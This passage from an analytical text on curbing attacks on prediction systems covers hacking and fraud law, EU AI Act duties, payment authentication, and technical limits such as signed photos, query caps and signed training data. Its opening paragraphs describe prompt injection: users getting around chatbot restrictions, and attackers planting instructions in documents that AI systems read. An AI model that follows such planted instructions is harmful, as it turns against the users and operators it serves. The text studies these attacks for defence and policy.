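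Some lawyers think that *Van Buren* leaves more room for prosecution. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) considers prompt injection, in which a user words a request to get around a chatbot's built-in restrictions. He argues that these restrictions count as a gate because they are code, and he compares prompt injection to feeding commands to a database through a search box, which is illegal. He concedes that courts may ask whether the code was a real barrier or only a speed bump. His argument is strongest where the attacker extracts something the system was built to withhold. It gives little support for prosecuting an applicant who manipulates her credit score, because she gets a wrong score rather than withheld information.

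An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or document and wait for an AI system to read them. Khanna points out in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that this bypasses no access barrier, because the attacker writes only in his own document and the system has permission to read it. Rules that don't depend on unauthorised access can still cover some of these attacks. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Prompt Injection Hacking* reports that a Brazilian labour court sanctioned two lawyers in May 2026 over hidden white text in a document from a case before it. The lawyers' names were on the document, whereas the operator of an AI system often doesn't have the attacker's name.

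The newest appellate ruling, also narrow, concerns Perplexity's AI agent, which shopped on Amazon's website for customers who asked it to. Amazon sued, and on 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an injunction against the agent. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers communicated only with the customer's own machine. Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026) calls it the first appellate decision on how such laws apply to AI agents. The ruling was preliminary, concerned only hacking statutes, and might have gone the other way if the agent had been more autonomous or Perplexity's servers had connected directly to Amazon's. But it suggests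 that a company selling a tool that fills in other people's applications may not be liable under the CFAA, in which case the operator would have to pursue each user separately.

Writers disagree about whether Congress should extend the Act. *Zero Day Delivery Hacking Risks and the Use of Machine Learning* (2024), a paper on military logistics, calls for an amendment to cover attacks on machine learning better. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) suggests that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. In 2023, Musser and colleagues advised against new offences because a law against "AI hacking" could easily ban too much. They give the example of wearing sunglasses, which make faces harder for a recognition system to identify. Their advice still seems right for false information given to a credit-scoring system, which fraud law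 already punishes. It is less convincing for planted instructions and autonomous agents, where it may be unclear who, if anyone, has committed an offence.

### What a ban does to the attack rate

However broadly Congress writes a ban, it works only if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the stakes, outweighs what the attacker saves by faking (the deterrence condition described earlier). For a criminal penalty, that chance is the product of the chances that someone notices the false input, identifies the person behind it, brings him before a court and proves the case.

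Suppose that a lender notices 40% of false applications and that each of the three later steps succeeds half the time. The chance of punishment is then 5%. If faking saves the attacker 40% of the loan's value, and he keeps the loan unless a court convicts him, he must stand to lose at least eight times the loan's value to be deterred. If he uses a stolen identity, or lives in a country that will not extradite him, one of these probabilities is close to zero and no realistic penalty would deter him. Penalties also do not apply to an attacker who breaks no rule.

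A ban lowers the attack rate, the share of predictions that the system makes on attacked inputs, without making the system better at handling the attacks that remain. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications are false. Local people submit 30 of these under their own names and succeed 20% of the time, and a fraud ring abroad submits the other 20 and succeeds 90% of the time. If a new law leads all the local people to apply honestly, the attack rate falls from 5% to 2%, a drop of 60%. But the number of successful attacks falls only from 24 to 18, a drop of 25%, because the law deterred the attackers who succeeded least often.

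Terms of service constrain attackers even less. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that ordinary users do not read them and that a clause in a policy is unlikely to stop a sophisticated attacker. The terms mainly give the operator grounds to sue afterwards, which helps only if the operator can find the attacker. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* recommends building systems that keep suitable logs and raise an alarm during an attack, so that investigators can trace who was responsible. Better logs make punishment more likely for attackers within reach of the courts, but not for a criminal ring abroad if the logs lead only to a stolen identity.

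### Passport photos that the applicant never handles

A legally required route for submitting data can stop attackers whom courts can't reach. Germany adopted one to counter face morphs, photos that blend two people's faces. If a passport office accepts a morph, both people may be able to travel on the same passport, because each looks enough like the photo to pass a check by a border guard or a face recognition system.

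Passport applicants in Germany used to bring a printed photo, which they could alter beforehand. Since 1 May 2025, either the passport office takes the photo or a registered photographer sends it to the office through a secure digital channel, although offices could still accept paper photos during a transition that ended in July 2025. Applicants can still change their hair or wear make-up, but because they no longer handle the image, they need a dishonest photographer or a way into the channel to submit a morph.

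A passport office can instead let people bring their own photos and try to detect the morphs. NIST published guidelines on this in August 2025. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photos, the best programs that examine a single image can detect up to 100% of morphs if they were trained on examples from the same morphing software. For morphs from unfamiliar software, the rate can fall well below 40%. Programs that compare the suspect image with a second, trustworthy photo detect a steadier 72% to 90%, but a passport office may not have such a photo.

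Suppose 100 of a million applications contain a morph. A detector that catches 40% of morphs finds 40 and also flags 9,999 honest people, so staff must investigate about 250 alarms for each morph they find. Even a detector that caught every morph would produce about 100 alarms for each one if it flagged as many honest people. Controlling the route avoids this problem because it does not require anyone to recognise a morph.

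NIST's figures come from test images already known to be morphs or genuine photos. They can show how well a detector handles those kinds of morph, but not how many real applicants submit one or what Germany's rule achieved. Counting the morphs that officials discover before and after the rule would not reliably show either, because the share they discover can also change. If officials found 10% of 200 morphs one year and 40% of 50 the next, they would report 20 in both years, although the number of morphs had fallen by three quarters.

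Two other comparisons would be more informative. When people renew their passports, officials could compare the old photo with the new one taken under supervision to estimate roughly how common morphs used to be, though this would miss criminals who never renew. Officials could also have testers try to get morphs through the old and new routes. That would measure what an attacker can still do, but not how many people try.

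The rule also does nothing about documents that already exist. A German passport for an adult is normally valid for ten years, so border guards may meet photos from the old route until 2035. They also see passports from countries that still let applicants bring their own pictures. If $F_1(x)$ contains the inputs that an attacker can present through the controlled route and $F_2(x)$ those that remain possible through another, the feasible set is the union of the two, and

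$$R(F_1\cup F_2)\ge\max\{R(F_1),R(F_2)\}.$$

The border system's residual loss is at least what it would be if the weaker route were the only one. Closing one route may still reduce the number of attacks, because not every criminal can get the other kind of passport.

### Payments that need a second proof

European payment law also restricts how payments can be made. Its rules on strong customer authentication normally require a person who pays electronically to prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Stolen card details alone are therefore no longer enough. For online payments, the proof must also be tied to the amount and the payee, so a thief cannot intercept an approval and reuse it for a different payment.

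In a joint report of December 2025, the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at 4.2 billion euros in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Card payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it. Fraud rates were much higher when the payee was outside the area, where the merchant's bank may not have to support strong authentication.

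We can't tell from the total whether the rule works, because nobody knows what the total would have been without it. Banks introduced authentication for online card payments gradually between 2019 and 2021, just as the pandemic moved much shopping online, so comparing earlier and later years mixes the effects of the two changes.

Comparisons of authenticated and unauthenticated payments are subject to selection bias. A bank may skip authentication for an online payment it judges to be low-risk, but only if the bank's fraud rate is low enough. For card payments, the rate may not exceed 0.13% for amounts up to 100 euros, 0.06% up to 250 euros, and 0.01% up to 500 euros. These exempt payments would have been safer than average anyway, so comparing them with authenticated payments makes authentication look less useful than it is. Other unauthenticated payments, such as telephone orders, fall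 outside the rule and may be riskier than average, which could make authentication look more useful than it is. The published difference is consistent with a real benefit but does not measure its size.

The comparison between payees inside and outside the area has another flaw, because thieves can shift their fraud outside it. Suppose each group started with 200 frauds, on equal numbers of payments, and the rule only moved 100 frauds from inside the area to outside. The fraud rate outside would then be three times the rate inside, but the total would still be 400. Such a gap is good evidence that authentication hinders thieves, but it doesn't show how much fraud the rule prevented and how much it displaced.

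A bank could measure the effect properly on payments that qualify for an exemption, because it may still authenticate them. It could ask for the second proof on a random half and compare fraud in the two halves. A thief would not know in advance which half his payment would fall in. The bank would also see how many honest customers give up when asked for a code, which fraud figures don't show.

Even perfect authentication confirms only who is paying. A fraudster who pretends to be the victim's bank can persuade her to approve a transfer herself, using her own password and phone. A fraud detector that has learned to treat authenticated payments as safe will be worse at catching this than one that has not. An evaluator should therefore exclude attacks that use stolen card details from the feasible set wherever authentication applies, but keep payments that the real customer is tricked into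 making.

### What Article 15 requires of the maker

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act imposes the third kind of legal rule, a duty to build systems that resist attack. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from the creditworthiness category, so a bank's loan-scoring system may be covered when its card fraud detector is not.

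Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that Article 15 of the Act uses "robustness" differently from machine learning researchers. In the Act, robustness concerns unintended errors and faults, such as a change in the data after a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. Resistance to deliberate attacks comes under "cybersecurity". The article requires technical measures to address, where appropriate, attacks including poisoned data, inputs designed to mislead a model, and attempts to extract confidential information.

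The law requires a level of protection "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, must weigh its purpose against the current state of the technology, and may leave some risk if it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues note that a system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks, which is slightly less strict. They suggest this is because a provider has less control over what attackers do.

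The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements. Technical standards are supposed to supply them, and a provider that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. Until those standards are in place, much depends on what the provider chooses to measure. Nolte and colleagues point out that a model can look more robust under one measure of accuracy than under another. They also read the article as covering the whole system, including its databases and its processing of inputs, whereas researchers mostly test the model alone.

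Under that reading, what an attacker can feasibly do is relevant to compliance. A provider could reasonably argue that a credit score needs less protection against false incomes if every lender checks incomes with the employer. But the provider often sells the score to lenders and does not run the checks itself. If it assumes a check that a particular lender skips, the model may formally comply even though the system in use is easy to deceive.

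The article may not cover ordinary lying. Its cybersecurity clause concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A loan applicant is authorized to submit an application, and inventing an income does not exploit a flaw in the model if the lender simply believes her. A court might read the clause more broadly, since the list of attacks includes misleading inputs. For now, a score that complies with the article may still be vulnerable to false applications.

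None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that these include credit assessment systems. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date as 2 August 2028. An operator who buys a credit score in December 2026 therefore cannot assume that the provider has met Article 15.

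### The risk to people who test systems

Laws against attacking a system can also deter researchers who would test how well it resists attack. Researchers often have to attack a working system to find its weaknesses, and hacking law does not always distinguish them from criminals. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that the burden falls on the wrong people, because researchers read the terms of service and worry about prosecution, while serious attackers do neither. For example, if a ban deterred 90% of researchers and 10% of attackers, the operator would hear about fewer weaknesses and face nearly as many attacks.

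Some predicted before *Van Buren* that a narrow reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would improve security in the long run. Companies that could no longer rely on their terms of service would have to build technical defences, and researchers would be freer to test those defences. The effect on companies is less certain than the effect on researchers, because a company may do nothing, particularly if its customers bear the losses.

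The Court adopted the narrow reading, which reduced the risk, but how much depends on the footnote about contracts. Project DISCO, a technology policy site, reads the footnote as suggesting that contractual limits might still bind insiders, such as employees, while outsiders would be liable only for crossing a technical barrier. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* acknowledges that some uncertainty remains but predicts that courts will interpret the gates narrowly. A federal court had already found in 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, that academics who planned to break websites' terms of service for their research would not be committing a crime under the Act.

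The US Department of Justice went further in May 2022, when it revised its policy on charging people under the Act, as Security Boulevard reported at the time. The policy tells federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. This protection is useful but incomplete, because a later administration can withdraw it, and it does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own laws.

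An operator can reduce some of the remaining legal risk by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow stated rules. Musser and colleagues report that many organizations already run disclosure programmes that authorize or even invite outsiders to look for weaknesses, which settles whether their access was authorized. For a prediction system, the rules need to explicitly allow misleading the model, since a programme written for ordinary software may cover only bugs and break-ins.

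Neither *Van Buren* nor the Justice Department's policy protects a researcher who tests a lender by sending it false loan applications, because the legal risk comes from fraud law. She needs the lender's written permission, and they should agree to use invented applicants and make sure that no loan is paid out. The lender then controls which attacks she may try, so readers of her results should ask to see the terms of the permission.

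## Limits set by technology

Germany's passport rule depends on a secure channel between the photographer and the passport office. Without it, the rule would only forbid applicants from altering their photos. Other technical measures can reveal that someone has changed a file, or restrict who may use a model, how often and for how long.

Many of these measures rely on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single pixel of a photo gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. Anyone who has the original file's hash can therefore check whether a copy has been changed.

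The check is useless if an attacker can replace the hash along with the file. A digital signature prevents this. The device that creates the file uses a secret number, called a private key, to sign the hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can sign the hash, so an attacker who alters the file cannot sign its new hash.

### A fingerprint for medical images

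*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) proposed using hashes to protect medical data. Its main example is a photo of a harmless mole, which a neural network classifies as benign with more than 99% confidence. Adding a calculated pattern of noise that no person can see makes the network classify the mole as malignant with 100% confidence.

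If an insurer pays for removing a mole only when a classifier labels it malignant from a photo, a dishonest clinic might alter its photos to get paid for removing harmless moles. Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a hash of each photo when it is taken. Investigators could compare it with the hash of the file that reached the classifier, and a mismatch would mean that the file had changed in between.

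If the insurer compares the hashes before every decision and rejects any mismatch, the feasible set no longer includes altered photos. If it compares them only when it investigates a clinic, altering a photo is still possible but riskier. In both cases, the check detects only changes made after the photo is taken.

| What the clinic does | Does the hash reveal it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adds noise to the photo | Yes | The file no longer matches the original |
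| Rotates the photo on a computer | Yes | The file no longer matches the original |
| Holds the camera at a misleading angle | No | The misleading photo is the original |
| Photographs another patient's mole | No | The photo is genuine and unaltered |
| Photographs an altered picture on a screen | No | The camera has faithfully captured the screen |
| Leaves a true billing code off the claim | No | The code was never in the record |

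Finlayson and colleagues note that rotating an image to a particular angle can be enough to mislead a classifier. The hash changes if the clinic rotates the file, but a doctor who rotates the camera instead may give the classifier almost the same picture with a valid hash. The researchers call this a possible ethical grey zone, since a dermatologist could hold the camera at any angle.

A clinic that can run the classifier itself could also take many photos and submit one that gets the result it wants. If each photo of a benign mole has a 2% chance of being classified as malignant, independently of the others, 50 photos give a 64% chance of at least one such result. The insurer could have the camera number its photos and ask to see all of them, but honest doctors would then have to account for every blurred shot.

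The hash can't detect a substituted photo of another patient's mole, so the insurer needs a second check. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that retinal images, X-rays and skin photos are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The insurer could compare a new photo with earlier ones of the same patient, or search its files for the same mole under another name. It would still need the hash to detect added noise, which leaves the patient's identifying features intact. Even both checks together would miss a substitute if the insurer had no earlier photo of either patient.

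Doctors use billing codes to tell insurers what they diagnosed and treated, and an attack can be made entirely of true codes. According to the *Science* article, the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised against billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity because insurers were likely to refuse the combination. It recommended billing for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true. A hash could reveal that a code had been deleted from a finished record, but not that a doctor had chosen to leave it out from the start.

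The hash has one clear advantage over human review: comparing hashes reveals an altered photo without anyone having to settle the diagnosis. Experts often cannot say for certain whether a mole is cancerous, so a reviewer may find nothing to object to if an attacker alters only borderline photos.

Comparing hashes also flags harmless changes, because software that compresses, crops or converts a photo changes its hash. If that happens to one photo in a hundred and someone attacks one in ten thousand, about 99% of mismatches come from harmless changes. To avoid these false alarms, hospitals would have to send the classifier the original file or keep a signed record of every processing step. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues thought that verifying images throughout the process would be extremely costly, and warned that hospital systems are very hard to update. In 2013, for example, most hospitals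 still used a set of diagnostic codes published in 1978. The 2019 article, however, suggests that health care may be well suited to storing hashes because it is so strictly regulated.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris doubt that attackers would alter medical images, because doing so undetected takes considerably more effort than altering the medical record to the same effect. This is convincing for an outsider who has to break into a hospital's computers, but less so for a clinic that sends its own photos to an insurer. The clinic already has the photos, and the insurer may be running the classifier because it does not trust what the clinic writes in the record.

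### When doctors change the input to correct a mistake

In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) objects that storing hashes would also stop doctors from correcting the system's mistakes. Slee defines a workaround as an input designed to make the model correct an error, whereas an attack is designed to cause one. Researchers can tell the two apart in a laboratory because they know the right answer for each case. In a clinic, the right answer for a particular patient may be unknown, and then an attack and a workaround look identical.

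Slee cites a study by the legal scholar Jennifer Raso of welfare caseworkers in Ontario. After an automated system took over decisions about entitlement, the caseworkers learned to enter clients' details so that the decisions came closer to their own reading of the clients' needs and the law. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller and adds codes or phrases to the record so that an insurer's risk model approves the drug.

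Slee also complains that treating doctors as the most likely attackers takes the point of view of the insurer, or of the company that sells the insurer its model. Insurers can gain from wrongful refusals just as clinics can gain from false claims. He acknowledges that the *Science* article mentions these competing interests, but says its recommendations neglect attacks by insurers.

This is a dispute about $y$, the correct decision in the formula for residual loss. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 50 valid claims. Doctors get 30 of them through by adjusting the input, and dishonest clinics use the same methods to get 20 false claims paid. A perfect check stops all 50 adjustments. An insurer that treats its model's original decisions as correct will count 50 frauds prevented. If correctness depends on what the patients needed, the check has prevented 20 wrong payments and caused 30 wrong refusals.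 It then does more harm than good unless a wrong payment is at least one and a half times as bad as a wrong refusal.

The objection is stronger against policing written records than against hashing photos. Doctors have little reason to correct a classifier by editing pixels, and they can still retake a poor photo when photos are hashed. The workarounds that Slee describes mostly involve choosing what to enter in a record, which a hash of the finished record does not prevent. These workarounds would be at risk if an insurer used stored hashes to challenge every later correction to a patient's record.

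An insurer can answer much of the objection by letting doctors override the classifier. The doctor leaves the photo unaltered and records that she disagrees and why. The patient gets the treatment, and the insurer gets evidence of its classifier's errors, which a successful workaround would have hidden. An appeal can do the same more slowly, but Slee describes the route to an exception as a maze. He also cites a suggestion that some insurers routinely refuse claims because they know many doctors won't have time to appeal. If doctors appealed for only 5 of those 30 patients, the other 25 would go without treatment or pay for it themselves.

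An override that takes effect at once and is reviewed afterwards avoids the delay but gives dishonest clinics another way to cheat. The insurer would have to review enough overrides, and penalise false ones heavily enough, to satisfy the deterrence condition. It helps that a doctor has to sign a stated reason, because she could lose more by giving a false one than the claim is worth.

Hashes can also protect patients from an insurer. If the clinic keeps a signed hash of the photo it sent, the insurer cannot pass off an altered version as the original. The hash would not reveal that the insurer had tuned its classifier to refuse too many claims. That would require comparing the classifier's decisions with independent diagnoses.

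### Cameras that sign their photos

Some cameras now cryptographically sign photos as they take them. Many follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), under which the camera attaches a signed record called a Content Credential to the file. The record contains a hash of the photo and can include the time and place it was taken and any later edits. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases the decision to trust this record on the signer's identity.

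A valid credential shows that the photo and its record have not changed since signing, but C2PA stresses that it does not show the picture is true. Credentials are also optional and removable, and C2PA advises against judging a photo's trustworthiness only by whether it has one.

Accepting unsigned photos makes sense for news, but a prediction system that does so gets little protection from signatures, because an attacker can submit an altered photo without one. Signatures limit an attacker only if the operator refuses unsigned photos, which excludes honest people who lack a suitable camera. Even people who have one may have to pay to sign their photos. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the licence for its cameras costs 24.99 dollars a year and covers only still photos.

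Nikon's experience in 2025 shows how such a limit can fail. The company released image signing for its Z6III camera on 27 August. A photographer, Adam Horshack, then discovered that the camera would sign an image it had not taken. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported the next day that Nikon had suspended the service. Horshack later got the camera to sign an entirely AI-generated picture. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that he did not have to crack the camera's cryptography. The signatures were mathematically valid, but the camera did not control what it signed.

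Later in September, Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for its cameras' signing keys since the launch. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes two remaining gaps. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. The available checking tools also did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the signatures. Horshack's images correctly failed once someone turned that check on, and he asked the developers of one tool to make it the default.

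The revocation also hurt honest photographers, because Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing photos no longer counted as proof. The operator of a prediction system can enforce a revocation more easily than the public can, since it can choose its own checking tool and test every photo against an up-to-date revocation list. But revocation helps only after someone has found the fault. Before that, an evaluator who assumed that every signed photo came from the camera's sensor would have left out attacks that were possible.

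Apple (2026) argues that signing a photo only after the camera's software has processed it gives an attacker a chance to change it first. In an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, the sensor itself signs the raw pixels. Apple's servers then check that signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign the result. This also deals with harmless processing, because a trusted computer makes the only permitted changes. The phone obtains one time stamp before the photo and another after it, which would stop a clinic from passing off last year's photo as new. Apple can revoke fraudulent images without revealing who took them.

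In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026), who has argued for such cameras for more than a decade, considers the design the most reliable approach to capture so far, but notes that Apple has not specified whether its fraud analysis looks for photos of a screen. Sony says its own system can confirm that the subject was three-dimensional. Such a check might be less reliable for a close-up of a nearly flat mole, and it would not detect that the mole belonged to someone else.

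### Limits on access to the model

Most of these measures protect the data, but an operator can also limit how attackers use the model. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits, which help show how common attacks are, and a barrier people must pass before they get a prediction, such as signing up with a credit card or obtaining an access key. The barrier stops attackers from trying anonymously and for free. It should be harder to overcome than the model is to fool, so that it sets a minimum on the effort an attack requires.

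Raff and colleagues cite a Chinese government office that used face recognition to validate invoices. Fraudsters imitated other people's faces and obtained 77 million dollars. The office could have required people to register in person and given each of them a cryptographic key for signing invoices. Honest users would then have had to travel to the office, look after the key and replace it if they lost it. Requiring a credit card is more convenient for most people, but it excludes anyone who doesn't have one.

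A registered attacker can still learn from the system's answers and improve a false input one query at a time. A cap on queries interrupts this process, although it also gets in the way of a broker with many clients or an applicant who needs several attempts to complete a form correctly. The cap works only if accounts are hard to get. If an attack takes $N$ queries, each account allows $q$ of them and each account costs the attacker $a$, the accounts cost

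$$a\left\lceil\frac{N}{q}\right\rceil$$

in total, where the brackets mean rounding up. An attack that takes 10,000 queries, at 100 per account, needs 100 accounts. If each costs 5 dollars, the attacker pays 500 dollars, compared with 5 dollars if there were no cap. If accounts are free, the cap adds only the trouble of opening them.

Operators can also reveal less in each answer. Raff and colleagues suggest that a face recognition service, one of their case studies, report only whether a face matches. An attacker then can't be guided by a score rising or falling, which Kireev and colleagues' attack on card payments relied on. Attackers can still search using yes-or-no answers, but they usually need more of them, so a cap on queries stops them earlier in the search. However, honest applicants also can't see how close they came to approval or what they should improve.

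None of this limits an attacker who has a copy of the model or who prepares an attack on a similar model and tries it on the real one. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. But an attacker capped at three tries, each with an independent 33% chance, would still succeed at least once about 70% of the time.

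Attacks take time to build, so an operator can limit how long they are usable by retraining the model. If an attack takes ten days to build and stops working when the model changes, retraining every 90 days leaves the attacker 80 days to use it. Retraining every 14 days leaves 4 days, and retraining every 10 days leaves none. For this reason, Raff and colleagues describe quarterly retraining as slow.

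This calculation is too favourable to the defender. Retraining helps only if the new model differs from the old one in a way that matters to the attack, and two models that learned from much the same data may share a weakness. The attacker will probably also work faster the second time. Retraining does nothing to stop someone who invents a salary, as long as the lender believes whatever people declare.

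Frequent retraining can be hard on honest users, because the same application might succeed in March and fail in April. A hospital would need to test each new version before relying on it. The evaluator would also have to recalculate the residual loss after each retraining, since the old figure applies to a model no longer in use.

### Signing the training data

Every round of retraining is another opportunity for poisoning. Because poisoning changes the model $f$ instead of the inputs in $F(x)$, the residual loss has to include a second set. Write $D$ for the genuine training data, $G(D)$ for all the versions of it that an attacker could bring about, and $f_{D'}$ for the model that results from training on version $D'$. The worst average loss is then

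$$R(F,G)=\max_{D'\in G(D)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in F(x)}L\big(f_{D'}(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

Shrinking $G(D)$ cannot increase this loss, for the same reason that shrinking $F(x)$ cannot.

Raff and colleagues suggest limiting what an attacker can do to training data by signing each item together with its label. Signing only the photo of a mole would still let an attacker change its label from malignant to benign. If the signature covers both, changing either one makes the signature invalid, so the attacker can no longer tamper with data that the operator has already collected and labelled.

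An attacker can still either alter a photo before anyone labels it or get hired as a labeller and sign false labels. As with Nikon's cameras, the signatures would be valid even though the content was false. Having several people label each item makes a dishonest labeller less effective, but it multiplies the work. Honest labellers also have to sign an item again to correct a mistake.

Since these attacks affect only new data, the operator can go back to an earlier version that it knows to be sound, but this also discards honest work. If labellers add 10,000 items a month and one of them has been dishonest for three months, going back discards 30,000 items. If each labeller had a separate key, the operator could remove only the dishonest labeller's items.

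Signatures do little to protect a system like Tay that learns directly from the public, because they would preserve whatever people sent. For such systems, Raff and colleagues recommend vetting the incoming data and reviewing each update before release, which also makes the system adapt more slowly to honest users.

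## Limits that are assumed and limits that hold

Hashes, query caps and secure channels restrain an attacker only where they are installed and working. An evaluation can restrict its simulated attacker without them, because one line of code can stop the search for attacks from changing an applicant's income. A limit is assumed if the evaluator only supposes it, and enforced if something in the world imposes it on the attacker.

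| Restriction | As an assumption | As an enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants cannot misstate their income | The evaluator freezes the income column | The lender takes the figure from the employer's payroll |
| Clinics cannot alter a photo | The evaluator leaves altered photos out of the test | The insurer rejects any photo that doesn't match its hash |
| Attackers get 100 queries | The evaluator stops the search after 100 | The operator blocks the account after 100, and new accounts are hard to get |

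Both versions give the same residual loss, because the calculation doesn't depend on where the limit came from. Let $A(x)$ be the inputs that the evaluator assumed to be possible and $F(x)$ the inputs that are really open to the attacker. As with estimated attack costs, $R(A)$ is sure to be an upper bound on $R(F)$ only if $A(x)$ contains every input in $F(x)$. The evaluation can't establish that it does, so someone has to find out how the lender actually handles applications before $R(A)$ can be treated as an upper bound on the loss in use.

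In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the residual loss was 20 bad loans if nobody could fake income or assets, and 300 if everyone could. An evaluator who assumes neither can be faked will report 20 even if the lender believes whatever people declare.

Partial enforcement needs the same scrutiny. Suppose the lender checks both figures at the source but lets one application in ten through because the source never replies. If this happens at random, the expected loss is 20 + 0.1 × 280 = 48 bad loans. If applicants can prevent a reply, for instance by naming an employer that has closed, the loss is 300 again.

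An attack that succeeds under an assumed limit reveals a weakness if a real attacker could carry it out. Finding no successful attack under that limit is little evidence that the system is secure. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that greater robustness has no clear relationship to security unless the defender is certain of what constrains the attacker.

### Cheaper routes around the model

Researchers have often justified work on tiny perturbations by imagining an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead. Covering it with a bag would also work. A subtle alteration takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on the model in the car. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens.

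If an attacker knocks over a road sign and a car drives past it, the classifier has arguably made no mistake, because there is no standing sign to recognise. A test of the classifier alone could miss this attack, however large a perturbation it allowed. Safety depends on how the rest of the car handles the missing sign. Designers already have to deal with signs that the wind has blown over, junctions where a sign is missing, and pedestrians with road signs printed on their shirts. A classifier that resists subtle alterations but recognises ordinary signs less accurately might make the car less safe.

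An attacker who can reach the same outcome by several routes need only pay for the cheapest. Raff and colleagues consider it much easier to alter a patient's written record than to alter a medical scan undetected. Suppose altering the record costs 500 dollars and altering the scan costs 5,000. A hash that makes the scan impossible to alter leaves the cost of the attack at 500 dollars. Securing the record would raise it to 5,000, and only then would it be worth protecting the scan. Malware authors can similarly get past antivirus software without attacking its model, by using ready-made "packing" tools to disguise a program's contents.

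An easier route can replace an attack on the model only if it leads to the same outcome. Knocking down a stop sign endangers every driver, so it would not suit an attacker who wanted to discredit one company's cars. The easiest route can also change. Raff and colleagues warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option.

### Moving to whatever nobody guards

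Attackers can also switch to a feature or channel of the same system that has weaker checks. AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, has found many receipts that employees faked with AI. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, the company's co-founder says employees deliberately keep the amounts below most companies' thresholds for automatic approval. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports figures that fit this explanation, with 745 employees submitting 1,471 fakes worth $148,143, or about $101 each.

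Small amounts don't prove that the employees were avoiding a threshold, because many honest receipts are small too. A company could look for an unusual number of claims just below the threshold, much as Garmaise did with reported assets near round numbers. If the company then moved the threshold and the cluster moved with it, that would be strong evidence that employees were avoiding the threshold.

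Australian mortgage fraud shows how the channels open to an attacker matter. Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest home lender, reported itself to the authorities in 2026 over about a billion Australian dollars of suspect loans. Mortgage Professional's *Commonwealth Bank uncovers $1bn in suspected home loan fraud* quotes the bank as citing attempted fraud through brokers and referrals. In August, AUSTRAC, the government's financial intelligence agency, announced the results of a joint analysis of data from ten banks. Martin (2026), in *AUSTRAC uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud, FBAA calls for industry unity*, reports that the analysis found inflated incomes and fake payslips, and that the same brokers, accountants and law firms kept appearing.

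Sean Quagliani, whose company Fortiro sells tools for detecting forged documents, thinks criminals moved to mortgage fraud from other methods. He told Martin that reforms had cut sophisticated fraudsters off from other ways of laundering money, such as gambling, and that criminals always exploit the weakest link. But AUSTRAC's chief executive says in the agency's *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders* that the project found no evidence of widespread money laundering. The investigation is therefore good evidence that fraud recurs through particular intermediaries, but weak evidence that it moved there from somewhere else.

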